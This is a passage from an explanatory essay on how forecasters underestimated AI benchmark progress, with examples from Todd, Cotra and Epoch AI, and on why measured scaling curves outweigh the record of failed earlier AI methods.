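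Benjamin Todd expected more progress than most, but his predictions were still too low. He predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, by the end of 2026. It scored 40% a year early and 94% by September 2026. He predicted 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026, but AI reached 53% in 2025.

AI researchers' forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 of them, the median forecast for when AI would solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one of those problems in September 2026, though that result still awaited formal validation. The computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium Prize problem, followed in November, about 28 years ahead of the median forecast.

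Todd gives two reasons for his errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he assumed it would partly return to the older trend. He also misjudged increases in low scores. A rise from 2% to 4% looks trivial, but on a logarithmic scale it is as large as a rise from 10% to 20%.

Short-range forecasts were sometimes accurate. Epoch AI found that the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. But for Cybench, a test of hacking skills, the median forecast was 62% and the result was 82%. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected little effect on employment and economic output by now. People underestimated progress on benchmarks more than AI's effect on the economy, which is consistent with AI performing better on tests than in ordinary work.

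Even forecasters' corrections can go wrong. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, whose evolution anchor had estimated the compute needed to replay evolution, predicted that the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. In March, she judged this much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), because a new model had reached about 12 hours. But the uncertainty range for that measurement was 5.3 to 66 hours, and METR's November figure of up to 27 hours is close to her original forecast. The tasks had changed by then, so the match may be partly luck.

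### Why earlier failures are weak evidence against a measured curve

Most AI methods have disappointed their supporters, so when nobody has measured anything, it is sensible to start by assuming that the current one probably will too. That record matters much less once a few demanding forecasts about a method have come true.

Direct measurements of a method can quickly outweigh a poor record for other methods. In an invented example, suppose that only 10% of methods keep scaling, and that those methods have a 90% chance of staying on their predicted curve when compute rises a hundredfold, while the others have a 10% chance. One successful forecast raises the probability that a method keeps scaling from 10% to 50%, and a second, independent success raises it to 90%.

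The older methods also failed for specific reasons. Cyc needed people to enter its knowledge by hand, genetic programming relied on small changes that usually had no effect, and theorem provers faced searches that grew exponentially. Similar optimism about neural networks trained on text doesn't show that they have the same problems. None of the older methods had a long, successful scaling curve that suddenly broke. Where people measured a curve early, as Ken Thompson did with Belle, it was a good guide to later progress.

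A scaling curve supports claims only about what it measures. Pretraining laws support predictions about loss while there is enough text, but they are much weaker evidence for predictions about jobs. Khatri and colleagues found that a curve for reinforcement learning can flatten within a single run. Data from the method itself, such as a pass rate that levels off or a loss that stays above its predicted value, would be much better evidence against a current scaling claim than the history of Cyc or Tierra.
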